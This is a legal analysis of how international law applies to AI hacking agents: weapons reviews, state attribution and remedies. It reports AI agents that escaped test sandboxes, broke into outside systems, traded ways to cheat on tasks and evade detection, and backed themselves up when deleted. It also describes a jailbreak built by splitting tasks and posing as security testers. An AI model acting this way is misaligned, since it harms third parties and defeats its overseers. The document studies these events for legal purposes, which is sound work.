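States are also supposed to check a weapon before anyone uses it. During the negotiation of Additional Protocol I, some states proposed an international body to assess new weapons, but few others supported the idea, as Goussac and Liivoja recall in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025). Article 36 instead requires each party to determine for itself whether international law would prohibit a new weapon, means or method of warfare, and other states do not have to accept its conclusion.

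Scholars disagree about whether Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which requires states to review the legality of new weapons, is also customary law. The United States is not a party to the Protocol but reviews weapons as a matter of policy. Rule 110 of Tallinn 2.0 covers the legal review of cyber weapons, and Vestner and Borgesano use it as a model for reviewing AI in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025).

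The first difficulty is deciding what counts as a cyber weapon. Vestner and Borgesano would include tools that can cause harm and destruction, as well as civilian software that an army acquires for use in conflict. They would exclude tools meant for use below the threshold of armed conflict. The *Law of War Manual* likewise accepts that some cyber capabilities are not weapons.

A hacking agent is hard to classify because the same agent can map a network, steal a password or wipe a server, depending on its instructions. An army could buy it for espionage, skip the legal review, and then use it for sabotage when war broke out. Goussac and Liivoja recommend that lawyers ask whether international law regulates any of the system's functions instead of arguing about its label. Since a hacking agent can destroy things, lawyers would have good reason to review it.

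The reviewers must then decide whether the agent is unlawful by nature. A weapon is unlawful if its users cannot direct it at a military objective or limit its effects. Vestner and Borgesano give the example of malware that infects the computer of everyone who visits a website, whether soldier or civilian. The ICRC would go further for autonomous weapon systems, which it considers indiscriminate if a user cannot understand, predict and explain how they work and what effects they have. Many agents built on language models might fail that test, but the ICRC discusses cyber operations separately and does not explain whether the test covers them.

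Reviewers also need evidence, and much of it belongs to the companies that build the models. Goussac and Liivoja report that contracts and trade secrets can prevent companies from sharing it. Goussac and Liivoja also compare buying military AI to buying a service, because the supplier keeps changing the product after delivery.

These changes create the second difficulty. Under Tallinn 2.0, "significant changes" to a cyber weapon call for a new review, while minor changes that do not affect its operation do not. For AI agents, this distinction covers at least three situations:

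- **The company supplies a new version of the model.** This can be a significant change even if the product's name hardly changes, as with GPT-6 Astra and the much faster GPT-6.2 Astra.
- **The army gives the same model new tools or a new kind of target.** The software may be identical, but its likely effects are not, so the army should review it again.
- **The agent writes a new exploit during an operation.** It has arguably made a new weapon that no lawyer has seen. A review at this point would defeat the purpose of using an autonomous agent.

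In the third situation, lawyers could review the limits within which the agent may write exploits, since they cannot review each exploit. This would work only if the agent stayed within those limits, which engineers would have to test.

Germany combines its reviews of cyber tools with planning for each operation and with the duty to take precautions. This suits AI agents better than a single approval at the time of purchase, because by then the lawyers know the target. Buchan argues that a review should help commanders understand how to use AI lawfully, which is more useful than a yes or no.

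Jeff Biller, who teaches cyber law at the US Air Force Academy, predicts in the Lieber Institute's *The Law of Cyber Operations* (2026) that AI will act too fast for lawyers to approve each use against each target. He expects lawyers to instead approve broad categories of capability based on a system's design, training and testing. He also expects accountability to shift from operators to commanders and designers.

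Biller is probably right about defensive systems and very fast operations. But for operations that last many hours, speed is a weaker reason to give up individual approval. Design reviews cannot replace the precautions in Article 57, because the military advantage and the civilians at risk differ from one operation to the next. The reviews are also only as reliable as the tests they are based on. Vestner and Borgesano note that realistic simulations are hard to build, and the router mistake in the British test supports their point.

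Biller also points out that engineers who train a system to follow the law must specify what the law is, so governments that have avoided defining "attack" may have to choose a definition, at least internally. But a definition kept secret will do little to settle the dispute between states.

### The gap in US Directive 3000.09

The US Department of Defense already has rules that address many of these problems. Its *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. If a weapon's algorithms or targets later change substantially, it may need both approvals again. A weapon that cannot stay within its limits of time and area must stop or request further input from its operator.

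None of this applies to hacking agents, because the directive expressly excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities". Bobenrieth cites the directive as a policy that ensures legal review of AI systems, but it does so only for systems such as autonomous drones, not for a hacking agent that disables a railway. The directive therefore does not require senior officials to approve such an agent, or its designers to make it stop when it reaches its limits. The agent is still subject to the law of armed conflict and to the Pentagon's separate policy of reviewing cyber weapons.

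The exclusion may not last. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that the June 2026 memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), so outsiders may find it hard to tell how well the rules work even if the new version covers cyber capabilities.

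## Attributing an AI-run operation to a state

The rules on sovereignty, intervention and force bind only states, so a victim has to show that an operation was a state's act, as was assumed in the hospital example. Under Article 2 of the Articles on State Responsibility, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct is legally attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. A criminal gang that empties a foreign bank breaks national law, but a state has broken international law only if the gang's conduct is attributable to it.

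Attribution involves three tasks. Investigators identify the machines, people or organisation that carried out the operation (technical attribution). Lawyers decide whether the law treats those people's conduct as a state's (legal attribution). The victim may then have to prove both to a court or to its allies. Police may learn a hacker's name without learning who gave the orders, while a spy agency may know who gave them but be unable to prove it because it cannot expose its informant.

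*The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025) also distinguishes political attribution, in which a government publicly blames another state. Such an accusation often rests on intelligence and cannot by itself justify countermeasures, which require a wrongful act legally attributable to the accused state.

Schmitt argues that autonomy can make it harder to identify who carried out an operation but does not make legal attribution harder, because attribution depends on the relationship between the state and the people conducting the operation. This is right for soldiers, but for private hackers attribution also depends on what the state told them to do, and an AI agent may do something nobody told it to do.

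### The legal tests

Articles 4 to 11 contain the tests for attribution, and Chen and colleagues find wide agreement that they reflect customary law. Tallinn 2.0 restates the main tests in three rules. Rule 15 covers state organs and bodies with public powers, Rule 16 covers organs on loan from another state, and Rule 17 covers private actors. For AI agents, the most important difference between the tests is how they treat conduct that exceeds orders.

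| Article | Whose conduct counts as the state's | If they exceed their orders |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | State organs, such as an army or an intelligence agency | Still the state's act, under Article 7 |
| 5 | Persons or bodies that national law empowers to exercise public authority, when they act in that capacity | Still the state's act, under Article 7 |
| 8 | Private persons or groups acting on a state's instructions, or under its direction or control | Generally not the state's act |
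| 11 | Anyone whose conduct the state later acknowledges and adopts as its own | The state's act only as far as the state adopts it |

The international lawyer Kubo Mačák argues that Article 8 contains three separate standards. A state gives instructions when it orders or requests a particular operation, even if it gives little detail. Direction is continuing guidance that stops short of express orders. Control is power over the operation itself, and international courts have disagreed about how much control the law requires.

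### Effective control and overall control

In *Nicaragua v. United States*, Nicaragua argued that American support for the contra rebels made everything they did an American act. The International Court of Justice held the United States responsible for its own support, but not for the contras' conduct in general. According to the International Law Commission (2001), the contras' acts were attributable to the United States only in individual instances where it had taken part and given directions. Lawyers call this test "effective control". CCDCOE's *Attribution* explains that the state must be able to control how an operation begins, proceeds and ends.

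The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia chose a looser test in *Tadić* (1999), where it had to decide whether the war in Bosnia was international. It asked whether the Yugoslav authorities had "overall control" of the Bosnian Serb forces. To meet this test, the authorities had to help plan and supervise the forces' military operations as well as finance and equip them, but they did not have to control each operation.

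The International Law Commission notes that the tribunal was judging individuals, not states, and was deciding which rules of war applied. The International Court of Justice kept the effective control test in its 2007 judgment on genocide in Bosnia. Brazil, the Netherlands and Norway have expressly endorsed that test for cyber operations, while the ICRC prefers the overall control test for organised groups. Chen and colleagues accept that states could develop overall control into a special rule for cyberspace, but consider it premature to say they have.

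### A military unit's agent that exceeds its orders

The easiest case is an agent run by a state's own armed forces. If a military unit orders an agent to map a foreign power company's network without changing anything, and the agent shuts down a substation, the shutdown is attributable to the unit's state. Schmitt adds that this is true whether or not the unit foresaw, or could have foreseen, the result. Foresight may matter to the later question of whether the state breached a particular rule.

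Marques relies on Article 7, which makes a state answerable for organs that exceed their authority. The article refers to an "organ, person or entity", so its wording fits an officer who disobeys orders better than an AI agent, which is none of these. But a lawyer does not need to stretch the wording to cover the agent, because if the agent is the unit's tool, shutting down the substation is the unit's own act under Article 4. Article 7 is needed only if the soldiers broke orders, for example by launching the agent without permission.

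Malik, Nayak and colleagues rely on the same article in an October 2026 paper in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*. They argue that when a military cyber command fields an autonomous system, attribution does not depend on who or what acted. Other writers more often turn to Article 8, perhaps because the word "control" seems to suit a machine. Malik and colleagues respond that Article 8 is for non-state actors and brings in the *Nicaragua* test, under which even financing, equipping, choosing targets and planning an operation were not enough for attribution. Applying it to a state's own forces would make the victim's case harder for no reason.

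Article 8 of the Articles on State Responsibility refers to "a person or group of persons", so it cannot apply to the agent itself. Nor is it needed to attribute the conduct of the soldiers who launch the agent, because they already belong to a state organ. If effective control of the agent were the test, a state could escape responsibility by giving up control, for instance by launching an agent it could not stop.

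The framework that Malik and colleagues build on this argument is less convincing. It defines technical attribution as proof that a system under a state's "effective control" carried out the operation, which brings back the phrase they had rejected. It also requires a record that identifies the unit or commander who deployed the system. Stuxnet still does not meet that standard for operational attribution. But Article 4 covers "any State organ", so a victim does not have to know which agency carried out an operation if it can show that it must have been one of several in the same state.

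A state still has two possible defences. The first is that the conduct was private. If an officer uses the unit's AI agent to steal money for himself, the theft is not the state's act. An AI agent has no private capacity, so this defence depends on what the people using it were doing. The second is *force majeure*, which under Article 23 excuses a state when an unforeseen event beyond its control makes it materially impossible to meet an obligation. A state cannot rely on *force majeure* if it caused the situation or assumed the risk of it, and a state that launches an autonomous agent has usually done at least one of these.

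### A contractor's agent

If the army buys an agent from a company and runs it, the army is the operator and Article 4 applies. Attribution is harder when a company runs the agent for the government. For example, a ministry might hire a security firm to copy files from a foreign government's server, and the firm's agent might also delete them.

Attribution may depend on the firm's legal status. If national law gave the firm public powers, Article 5 applies and the deletion is the state's act even if it broke the firm's instructions. Chen and colleagues give the example of private firms with contracts for national cyber defence, and accept that a contract can confer the necessary authority. But the powers must be governmental, and international law has no settled definition of governmental powers. Breaking into foreign networks for a government looks governmental, while testing the government's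 own network may be just a commercial service.

If the firm has no public powers, the victim has to rely on Article 8. Under the Commission's commentary (reproduced by the legal database IHRDA), the state must have directed or controlled the specific operation, and the conduct must have been "an integral part" of it. The state is not responsible for conduct that was only incidentally connected with the operation and escaped the state's direction or control. The ministry could therefore accept responsibility for the copying but deny it for the deletion.

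This defence is weaker if the state gave broad instructions. A ministry that tells a firm to get the files by whatever means work can hardly object to the means the agent chose. Germany's published position, which also helps the victim, is that a state must control the operation but does not need detailed insight into its technical particulars. Under that position, a ministry could not escape responsibility just because it did not know which commands the agent would use.

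The ministry has a better argument if the contract forbade any changes to the server. That seems fair if the ministry meant the ban and checked that the agent could comply. But a government could also write limits that it expects the agent to ignore, then cite them afterwards. The texts do not address this directly. A court could reasonably ask whether anyone had tested if the agent would obey the limits, and whether the ministry kept using the same agent after it had broken them.

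A firm can also be so closely tied to the government that it becomes a state organ in fact. This requires "complete dependence" on the state, so most contractors would not qualify. Chen and colleagues suggest that a joint emergency team of officials and private specialists might qualify if the state keeps full authority over it.

### A proxy group with a commercial model

If a government tells hackers it does not employ to break into a particular company, their operation is attributable to the state under Article 8, whether they type the commands themselves or give the job to a commercial AI model. If the government only supports them, the operation is generally not attributable. Chen and colleagues list funding, tools, shelter and encouragement among the forms of help that are not enough. A state could therefore pay for a group's AI subscription without becoming responsible for every intrusion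 that followed, although the payment itself might breach a separate obligation.

The overall control test would cover more of these arrangements, since a state that helps to organise and plan a group's activities does not have to direct each operation. But the test applies only to organised groups, and Chen and colleagues doubt that many loose hacker collectives have enough structure to qualify. AI could leave even more operations outside the test. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes people working alone who sustained campaigns against several victims. A year earlier, such campaigns would have needed many skilled operators. One person with a set of agents is not an organised group, so even a court that followed *Tadić* would have to apply the effective control test.

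Attribution is harder to determine if a state builds the agent and gives it to the group. If the state loaded the agent with a list of targets, or designed it to attack only certain kinds of network, it could shape every operation without speaking to the hackers again. A victim could argue that the target list amounts to instructions, and that a remote off switch gives the state power to end each operation. Both arguments are plausible, but they extend cases about people who received orders from other people. An agent that would attack anything its user chose is more like an ordinary weapon, and supplying it would not be enough to attribute the operation to the state.

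A state can also take responsibility afterwards. In 1980 the International Court of Justice held Iran responsible for the continued occupation of the US embassy in Tehran, after its government approved the militants' actions. Chen and colleagues read Article 11 strictly, as requiring the state both to acknowledge the conduct and to assume responsibility for it, clearly and at the highest level. On this reading, praising patriotic hackers is not enough. Ireland's published position is looser and refers to "acts of support, approval and/or acquiescence". The Tallinn experts suggested that a state might also adopt an operation by using its own cyber capabilities to protect the operation from being shut down.

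### An agent that nobody told to attack

Some agents attack without being instructed to, as when OpenAI's agents compromised Hugging Face in July 2026. Those agents were run by a private company that is not an organ of the United States, and Article 8 requires a person or group acting for a state. None of the articles makes a state responsible for software merely because a company on its territory operates it. The intrusion would be attributable to the United States only if that state adopted it as its own. Otherwise, a victim would have to claim that the United States breached its own duties, such as due diligence.

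The result changes if a government department runs the agent. For example, a health ministry might ask an agent to collect foreign research on a disease, and the agent might break into a database it could not otherwise open. On Schmitt's reasoning, the break-in is attributable to the state even though nobody wanted it, because the ministry is a state organ and was doing official work. The ministry's lawyers would do better to argue that the break-in breached no international obligation than to contest attribution.

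A serious objection is that attribution applies to conduct, and the ministry could say that its only conduct was to request some research. The reply is that people normally act through tools, and an agent is useful because it chooses steps for its user. If the ministry can claim the research as its own work, it is hard to see why the break-in that produced it should not also count as its conduct. But the Articles date from 2001 and do not specify when a program's behaviour stops being its user's conduct.

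Outside interference makes attribution harder. If foreign hackers take over a ministry's computer and launch attacks from it, the attacks are not the ministry's conduct. According to Tallinn 2.0, as quoted by Malik and colleagues, an operation's origin in government infrastructure is "usually insufficient evidence" for attribution. The case is less clear if an outsider hides instructions on a web page and the ministry's agent reads and follows them. The ministry is still running the agent, but the outsider has chosen the target. The attack should probably be attributed to whoever took over the agent's goal, although the ministry may have been careless to leave the agent exposed. No published case settles this question.

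### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-documented AI-run operation that anyone has blamed on a state. In mid-September 2025 the company noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming agent. Over ten days it mapped the operation, banned accounts as it found them, and informed victims and authorities. The intruders had targeted about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions had succeeded.

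The operators built a framework that split the work into small tasks that each looked harmless. They told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Claude agents then worked in groups, mostly using open-source security tools rather than custom malware.

The 80 to 90 percent figure is Anthropic's own estimate of the model's share of the tactical work. In one sequence, the model spent one to four hours finding a flaw and preparing to exploit it, and the human operator then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the next step. People also approved the use of stolen passwords and decided which data to take. In a shorter summary, Anthropic wrote that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign. The company based its 80 to 90 percent estimate partly on the speed of the work, which reached several requests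 per second. It first reported thousands per second and corrected the figure the next day.

The model was also unreliable. Its results sometimes included passwords that did not work, or public information presented as a secret discovery, so the operators had to check them.

Anthropic attributed the intrusions with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it called GTG-1002. The full report describes them in some detail but does not explain what connected the group to the Chinese state. It names no ministry, military unit or individual.

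Fortune (2025) reported the finding together with Anthropic's stated level of confidence. According to The Express Tribune, several analysts objected that Anthropic had not released indicators of compromise, the technical traces that other security firms could look for in their own data. The Chinese embassy in Washington declined to comment. The Lieber Institute's workshop report called the group "allegedly" Chinese, while Kraprayoon and Ee first called the finding an assessment but then referred to "Chinese actors" as a fact. By September 2026, Anthropic was describing the campaign as the work of a "suspected state-sponsored" group.

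### From "state-sponsored" to a legal claim

"State-sponsored" is not a category in the Articles. The term could describe officers of an intelligence service, whose conduct would fall under Article 4, or a contractor, whose conduct might fall under Article 5 or 8. It could also describe criminals who receive money and protection from a state, but that support would not normally be enough to attribute their conduct to the state. Anthropic's finding of state sponsorship, even if correct, therefore does not yet support a legal claim against China.

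A victim state would have to build the rest of the case:

1. It would have to connect the accounts to real people, using evidence such as payments, internet addresses and the machines that received the stolen data.
2. It would have to connect those people to the state. Proof that they were serving officers on official business would be enough under Article 4. If they were private hackers, the victim would need evidence of instructions, direction or control for the particular intrusion.
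3. It would have to identify a breach. Espionage is not unlawful in itself, so the victim would have to show, for example, that the intruders damaged a system or interfered with a governmental function.

The human approvals could help with the second step. If an official approved the break-in and chose which data to take, the state directed the most important parts of the operation, even though the model did 80 or 90 percent of the work. Attribution does not legally depend on who did more of the work.

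The evidence on NotPetya, destructive malware that spread from Ukraine to many other countries in 2017, is closer to what a claim would need. In 2020 US prosecutors charged six named officers of Russia's military intelligence service. Malik and colleagues list some of the technical evidence, including code from earlier operations by the same group and infrastructure that overlapped with that used in a 2016 intrusion at the World Anti-Doping Agency. An indictment is not a judgment, and Germany notes that domestic tests for criminal liability may differ from those for attribution. But this indictment named officers of a state organ, so lawyers could argue for attribution directly under Article 4.

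### How AI changes the evidence

Investigators have long identified hackers by their habits. Hackers reuse code, prefer certain tools and tend to work office hours in their own time zone. France's published position lists methods of operation and the chronology of the perpetrator's activities among its evidence, and Estonia's mentions "established behavioural patterns".

AI weakens many of these clues. Two unrelated groups that use the same model and open-source tools may leave similar traces. An agent can work through the night, and its code need not resemble its operator's. Anthropic's 2026 report concludes that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind an operation, because individuals can now do work that once suggested a government.

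The same report describes a suspected Russian espionage operator whose agents checked whether security products had detected the operator's malware and, if so, rewrote it until it was no longer detected. The main purpose was to avoid defences, but rewriting malware also makes it harder to link operations by their shared code, which was part of the evidence on NotPetya. In 2020 an Israeli official said the attribution problem was becoming more theoretical as states improved their skills. AI gives some reason to think this trend could reverse.

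A commercial model runs on its provider's computers, and the provider may keep records of what users asked it to do. These records could show when a person chose a target, what the agent reported back and what the person then approved. Conventional evidence from a victim's network rarely reveals this information, which is particularly useful for Article 8, which depends on instructions, and for intervention, which depends on purpose. In the Russian case, Anthropic could see that an operator spoke Russian, used the name "JackPoterz" and was targeting more than twenty organisations, many connected with Ukraine. It judged its attribution consistent with public reporting that linked the operator to Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments associate with Russian intelligence.

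Even so, this evidence fell short of proof. A Russian speaker with Russian-looking targets could be an intelligence officer, a contractor or a volunteer. Provider logs have other limits too:

- Users can lie. In the 2025 campaign they claimed to be security testers, and a careful intruder could write prompts that point to another country.
- The account holder may be innocent. Anthropic describes criminals who used a stolen access key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.
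- The agent may be wrong about its own work. A log in which Claude reports stealing a password does not prove that the password was real, so investigators have to compare it with the victim's records.
- A provider sees only its own service. An intruder who runs an open-weight model on private computers leaves no logs with a provider, and a state that uses its own model keeps the logs itself.

The last limit is probably the most serious. The 2025 campaign became public because the intruders used an American company's model. A government with a good enough model of its own would have strong reason to use it instead.

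Investigators are also using AI. Anthropic's team relied heavily on Claude to analyse data from the campaign. Chen and colleagues think such tools can help process large amounts of evidence but do not change the standard of proof. Someone still has to explain each inference, which could be difficult if the main reason for a conclusion is that a model reached it.

### How much proof a state needs

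The Commission deliberately left questions of proof out of the Articles on State Responsibility, so they do not specify how much evidence a state needs. International courts have no single standard either. Chen and colleagues describe a range from prima facie evidence, which is enough if nobody rebuts it, through a balance of probabilities and "clear and convincing" evidence, to proof beyond reasonable doubt. For accusations as grave as genocide, the International Court of Justice has required "fully conclusive" evidence.

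Most cyber disputes never reach a court. Under Tallinn 2.0, a state deciding by itself how to respond must act as a reasonable state would in similar circumstances. Relevant factors include how reliable, direct and specific the information is, how much of it there is, and how important the right at stake is. Under the manual, the state should also be more confident when the alleged breach is more serious.

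By this standard, Anthropic's published finding would be a weak basis for acting against China. It comes from one company, does not identify a state organ and cannot be checked from the outside. A government with access to the logs and its own intelligence might be in a much better position. But according to the CCDCOE, a majority of the Tallinn experts held that a state that takes countermeasures against the wrong state acts wrongfully, even if its mistake was reasonable.

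Governments do not have to publish their evidence when they attribute an operation to a state. Canada, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States are among those that have said so, while Russia objects to public accusations without technical evidence. A UN expert group recommended in 2015 that states substantiate their accusations. It also warned that tracing an operation to a state's territory may not be enough to attribute it to that state.

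Neither the Chinese nor the European scholars accept that existing law requires a state to prove its innocence when an operation comes from its infrastructure. Some writers would impose this burden because the state has better access to the facts. Their reasoning is appealing for AI agents, since a government that runs its own model may hold the only useful logs, but the rule would be unfair to a state whose servers someone else had hijacked.

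The two teams disagree about whether a victim can rely on evidence it obtained unlawfully, for example by breaking into a foreign server to copy an agent's logs. The Chinese scholars argue from the principle of good faith that such evidence should not support a public accusation, and that a response based on it should not count as lawful. Their European colleagues would let the victim rely on it if the attribution is correct, but the victim would have to answer separately for the break-in. The leading case, *Corfu Channel* (1949), supports each side in part, because the International Court of Justice condemned Britain for sweeping mines in Albanian waters without permission but still relied on what the minesweepers had found. A victim can avoid this dispute if it can obtain a provider's logs with the company's consent or through a national court order.

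## What a victim state may demand and do in response

No state was behind the best-documented intrusions of 2026, in which AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were training or testing broke into other organisations' systems. Under the tests for attribution, these intrusions are not the conduct of the United States, where both companies are based. A victim state may still have a claim if the US government breached a duty of its own. In a few situations, the victim state may also protect itself, whoever is responsible.

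### Intrusions that no government ordered

The intrusion into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, began during a hacking test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that no OpenAI model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Agents stuck on such tasks found a way out of their closed environments and looked for answers on the internet. On 10 July they found working Hugging Face credentials that anyone could see, and by 12 July they had administrator access to several groups of the company's servers. One agent also took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud service, and used it as a base for later attacks.

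Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an autonomous system that took many thousands of actions, but the company did not know which model was behind it. OpenAI identified the model on 20 July and announced the finding the next day.

*OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (Seetharaman and Satter, 4 September) reported an earlier case, in which OpenAI agents took over DseWiki, a German site for programmers, in an episode that began in May. In more than 15,000 edits, the agents exchanged ways to cheat on tasks and avoid detection. When the moderator began deleting their pages in June, the agents made backups. Two people familiar with the matter said OpenAI had known about the episode for weeks.

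On 19 June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the aftermath from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August but did not email the responsible agency until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. Nobody at the agency noticed the email until the next afternoon, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

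Anthropic searched its own records after OpenAI's announcement in July. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude models broke into three organisations, with the earliest cases in April. The company had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. One model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems within about an hour. The two victims Anthropic had reached had not noticed the break-ins. In September the company identified a fourth case, from January, according to Reuters.

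A government body was running the agents in one incident. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 actions in July in which models it was testing tried to compromise real people and organisations. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails.

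There are probably other cases that nobody has explained. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites but could not trace most of the new sites to any company.

### How governments reacted

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, described the breach in a speech to the UN and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the late disclosure (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*). He said disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). His government set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and the breach has strengthened its case for an AI safety law in 2027.

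Since August, the European Union's AI Act has required companies whose models pose systemic risks to report serious incidents "without undue delay". *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* (Benton, 2026) says that the European Commission received such a report from OpenAI, and that two members of the European Parliament wanted the EU's AI Office to use its powers. In October the Commission demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *KI-Angriffe* (dpa-AFX, 2026). It was still assessing their replies on 6 December, and *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts the possible fines at up to 3 percent of yearly sales. But according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, and some argue that its research exemption covers the testing of unreleased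 models.

The companies' home state had fewer rules to enforce. Fortune (2026) quotes Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, as saying that the transparency laws passed in the United States so far would not cover these events.

### Claims against a state and claims against a company

A state that commits a wrongful act must stop it and make full reparation. It may have to restore what it damaged, pay compensation or apologise, and the victim may also ask for assurances that the act will not happen again. These are claims against states, so Australia cannot bring one against OpenAI for violating its sovereignty. It can prosecute or sue the company under national law, regulate the company's business in Australia, or ask the United States for help.

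Under Rule 24 of Tallinn 2.0, only an injured state may take countermeasures, so Hugging Face, as a company, could not have used international law to justify hacking OpenAI in return. It reported the intrusion to the police. Since both companies are American, no foreign state had an obvious claim unless the agents harmed servers or users abroad.

The British case is different because the institute is part of the government, so its tests are Britain's conduct. A foreign state whose citizens received the deceptive emails would not have to rely on due diligence, but it would still have to identify a breach. Fake accounts and emails that damaged nothing probably do not violate sovereignty, even for states that accept sovereignty as a rule. The institute helped GitHub remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had contacted, which is roughly what a claim for reparation would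 have achieved.

### What the home state owes

Due diligence is the most promising basis for a claim against the United States. Under Rule 6 of Tallinn 2.0, a state must exercise due diligence in not allowing its territory to be used for cyber operations that affect other states' rights and have serious adverse consequences for them. Rule 7 requires it to take all feasible measures to end such operations. The state is responsible for its own failure to act, so the victim does not have to attribute the intrusion to that state.

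The state must first know about the operation, though under the manual it is enough that it should have known. A company's knowledge does not automatically count as its government's. An OpenAI team saw agents reach the internet without permission in late May, and nothing in the company's account suggests that it told US officials then. But since 21 July at the latest, the US government has been in a position to know that American companies' agents can escape and break into other systems.

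This general knowledge is probably not enough. The Tallinn duty concerns particular operations that are under way or that someone has taken concrete steps to launch. No one takes such steps before an accidental escape. The Medicare breach apparently lasted about an hour, and OpenAI discovered it weeks later in a review of old records, so US officials could not have heard of it in time to stop it.

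A duty to prevent such escapes would help victims more, but under the manual, due diligence is not a general duty of prevention. That was reasonable for the problem the experts had in mind, since a government cannot find every hacker on its territory before an attack, and trying to would require intrusive surveillance. An AI company is easier to supervise because the government knows where it is and what it does. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on hazardous activities might be a closer model. They require a state to authorise lawful but risky activities in advance, assess the risk and take all appropriate measures to prevent significant cross-border harm. But they cover only harm with physical consequences, and states have not turned them into a treaty, so applying them to AI agents would be *lex ferenda*.

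The harm must also be serious. Tallinn 2.0 gives no exact threshold, but it does not require physical damage, and disrupting critical infrastructure could be enough. None of the known company incidents seems to come close. Albanese said that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage", according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026), and OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence that its model had deleted data. A private operation also counts only if it would have breached the victim's rights had the home state carried it out. This would be a further problem for Australia, because most of the Tallinn experts thought that remote copying by a state broke no rule.

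Feasibility is the easiest condition for a victim state to argue. The United States could require companies to test hacking agents on networks with no route to the internet, report escapes to the government and warn foreign victims quickly. The companies' own conduct suggests that these measures are practicable. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day it found the first suspicious records and notified its testing partner and the victims four days later. After the German case, OpenAI conceded that there was no "clear standard for how to report misalignment", according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, but a government could set one.

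### Whether due diligence is binding

States disagree about whether they have this duty. Its supporters rely on *Corfu Channel*, in which the International Court of Justice referred to every state's obligation not to allow its territory to be used knowingly "for acts contrary to the rights of other States". Albania had failed to warn British warships about mines in its waters. France, Germany and the Netherlands accept that the duty applies to cyber operations, and the Tallinn experts saw no reason to make an exception for computers.

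Opponents point out that a UN expert group addressed the subject in 2015 as one of its voluntary norms, writing that states "should" not knowingly allow such use of their territory. In 2021 the United States said that it had not identified the practice and *opinio juris* needed to show a general obligation. Britain and Israel have expressed similar doubts.

The supporters have a good argument from principle, since *Corfu Channel* did not depend on the technology involved. But the opponents include the home state of several leading AI companies, and a customary rule is hard to establish when the states it would affect most object to it.

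Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes in 2027 and shuts down a foreign hospital network for a week. The harm would probably be serious enough to trigger the duty. The victim state would argue that, after the events of 2026, the United States should have expected such an escape and could have required safer tests. This argument would be most convincing if officials had received reports of earlier escapes and let the company keep testing under the same conditions. The United States could reply that the duty isn't law and that, even under the manual, it began only when officials learned of that operation. The manual's text strongly supports the second reply, provided that officials then acted quickly.

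### Countermeasures

A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act that a victim state uses to make a wrongdoing state stop or repair its breach. If State B kept disrupting State A's ports, State A might disable the servers that State B was using. The conditions for countermeasures come from Rules 20 to 23 of Tallinn 2.0, their commentary and the Articles on State Responsibility.

State A may take countermeasures only if State B has breached an obligation that it owed to State A. State A may use them only to make State B comply, not to punish it, and must stop once State B complies. Before acting, State A must normally call on State B to comply, announce the countermeasure and offer to negotiate, although it can skip the announcement if it urgently needs to protect its rights. The countermeasure must be proportionate to the injury and, as far as possible, reversible. State A may not use force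 or violate fundamental human rights.

The incidents caused by companies do not meet the first condition unless the home state breached a duty of its own, so the dispute over whether due diligence is binding matters in practice. If it is binding, and the United States had ignored an escaped agent that was still doing serious damage, the victim state could have taken a countermeasure against the United States. The same countermeasure would be unlawful if due diligence is only a voluntary norm. Some lawyers are wary of the duty because it would let victims act against many states that had neither ordered nor wanted the original operation.

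### Necessity

A victim that does not know who is attacking may be able to rely on necessity. Under Rule 26, a state may break an obligation if that is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. It does not have to attribute the peril to anyone. If an agent of unknown origin is about to shut down a national power grid through a server in State B, the victim might lawfully disable that server even if State B has done nothing wrong.

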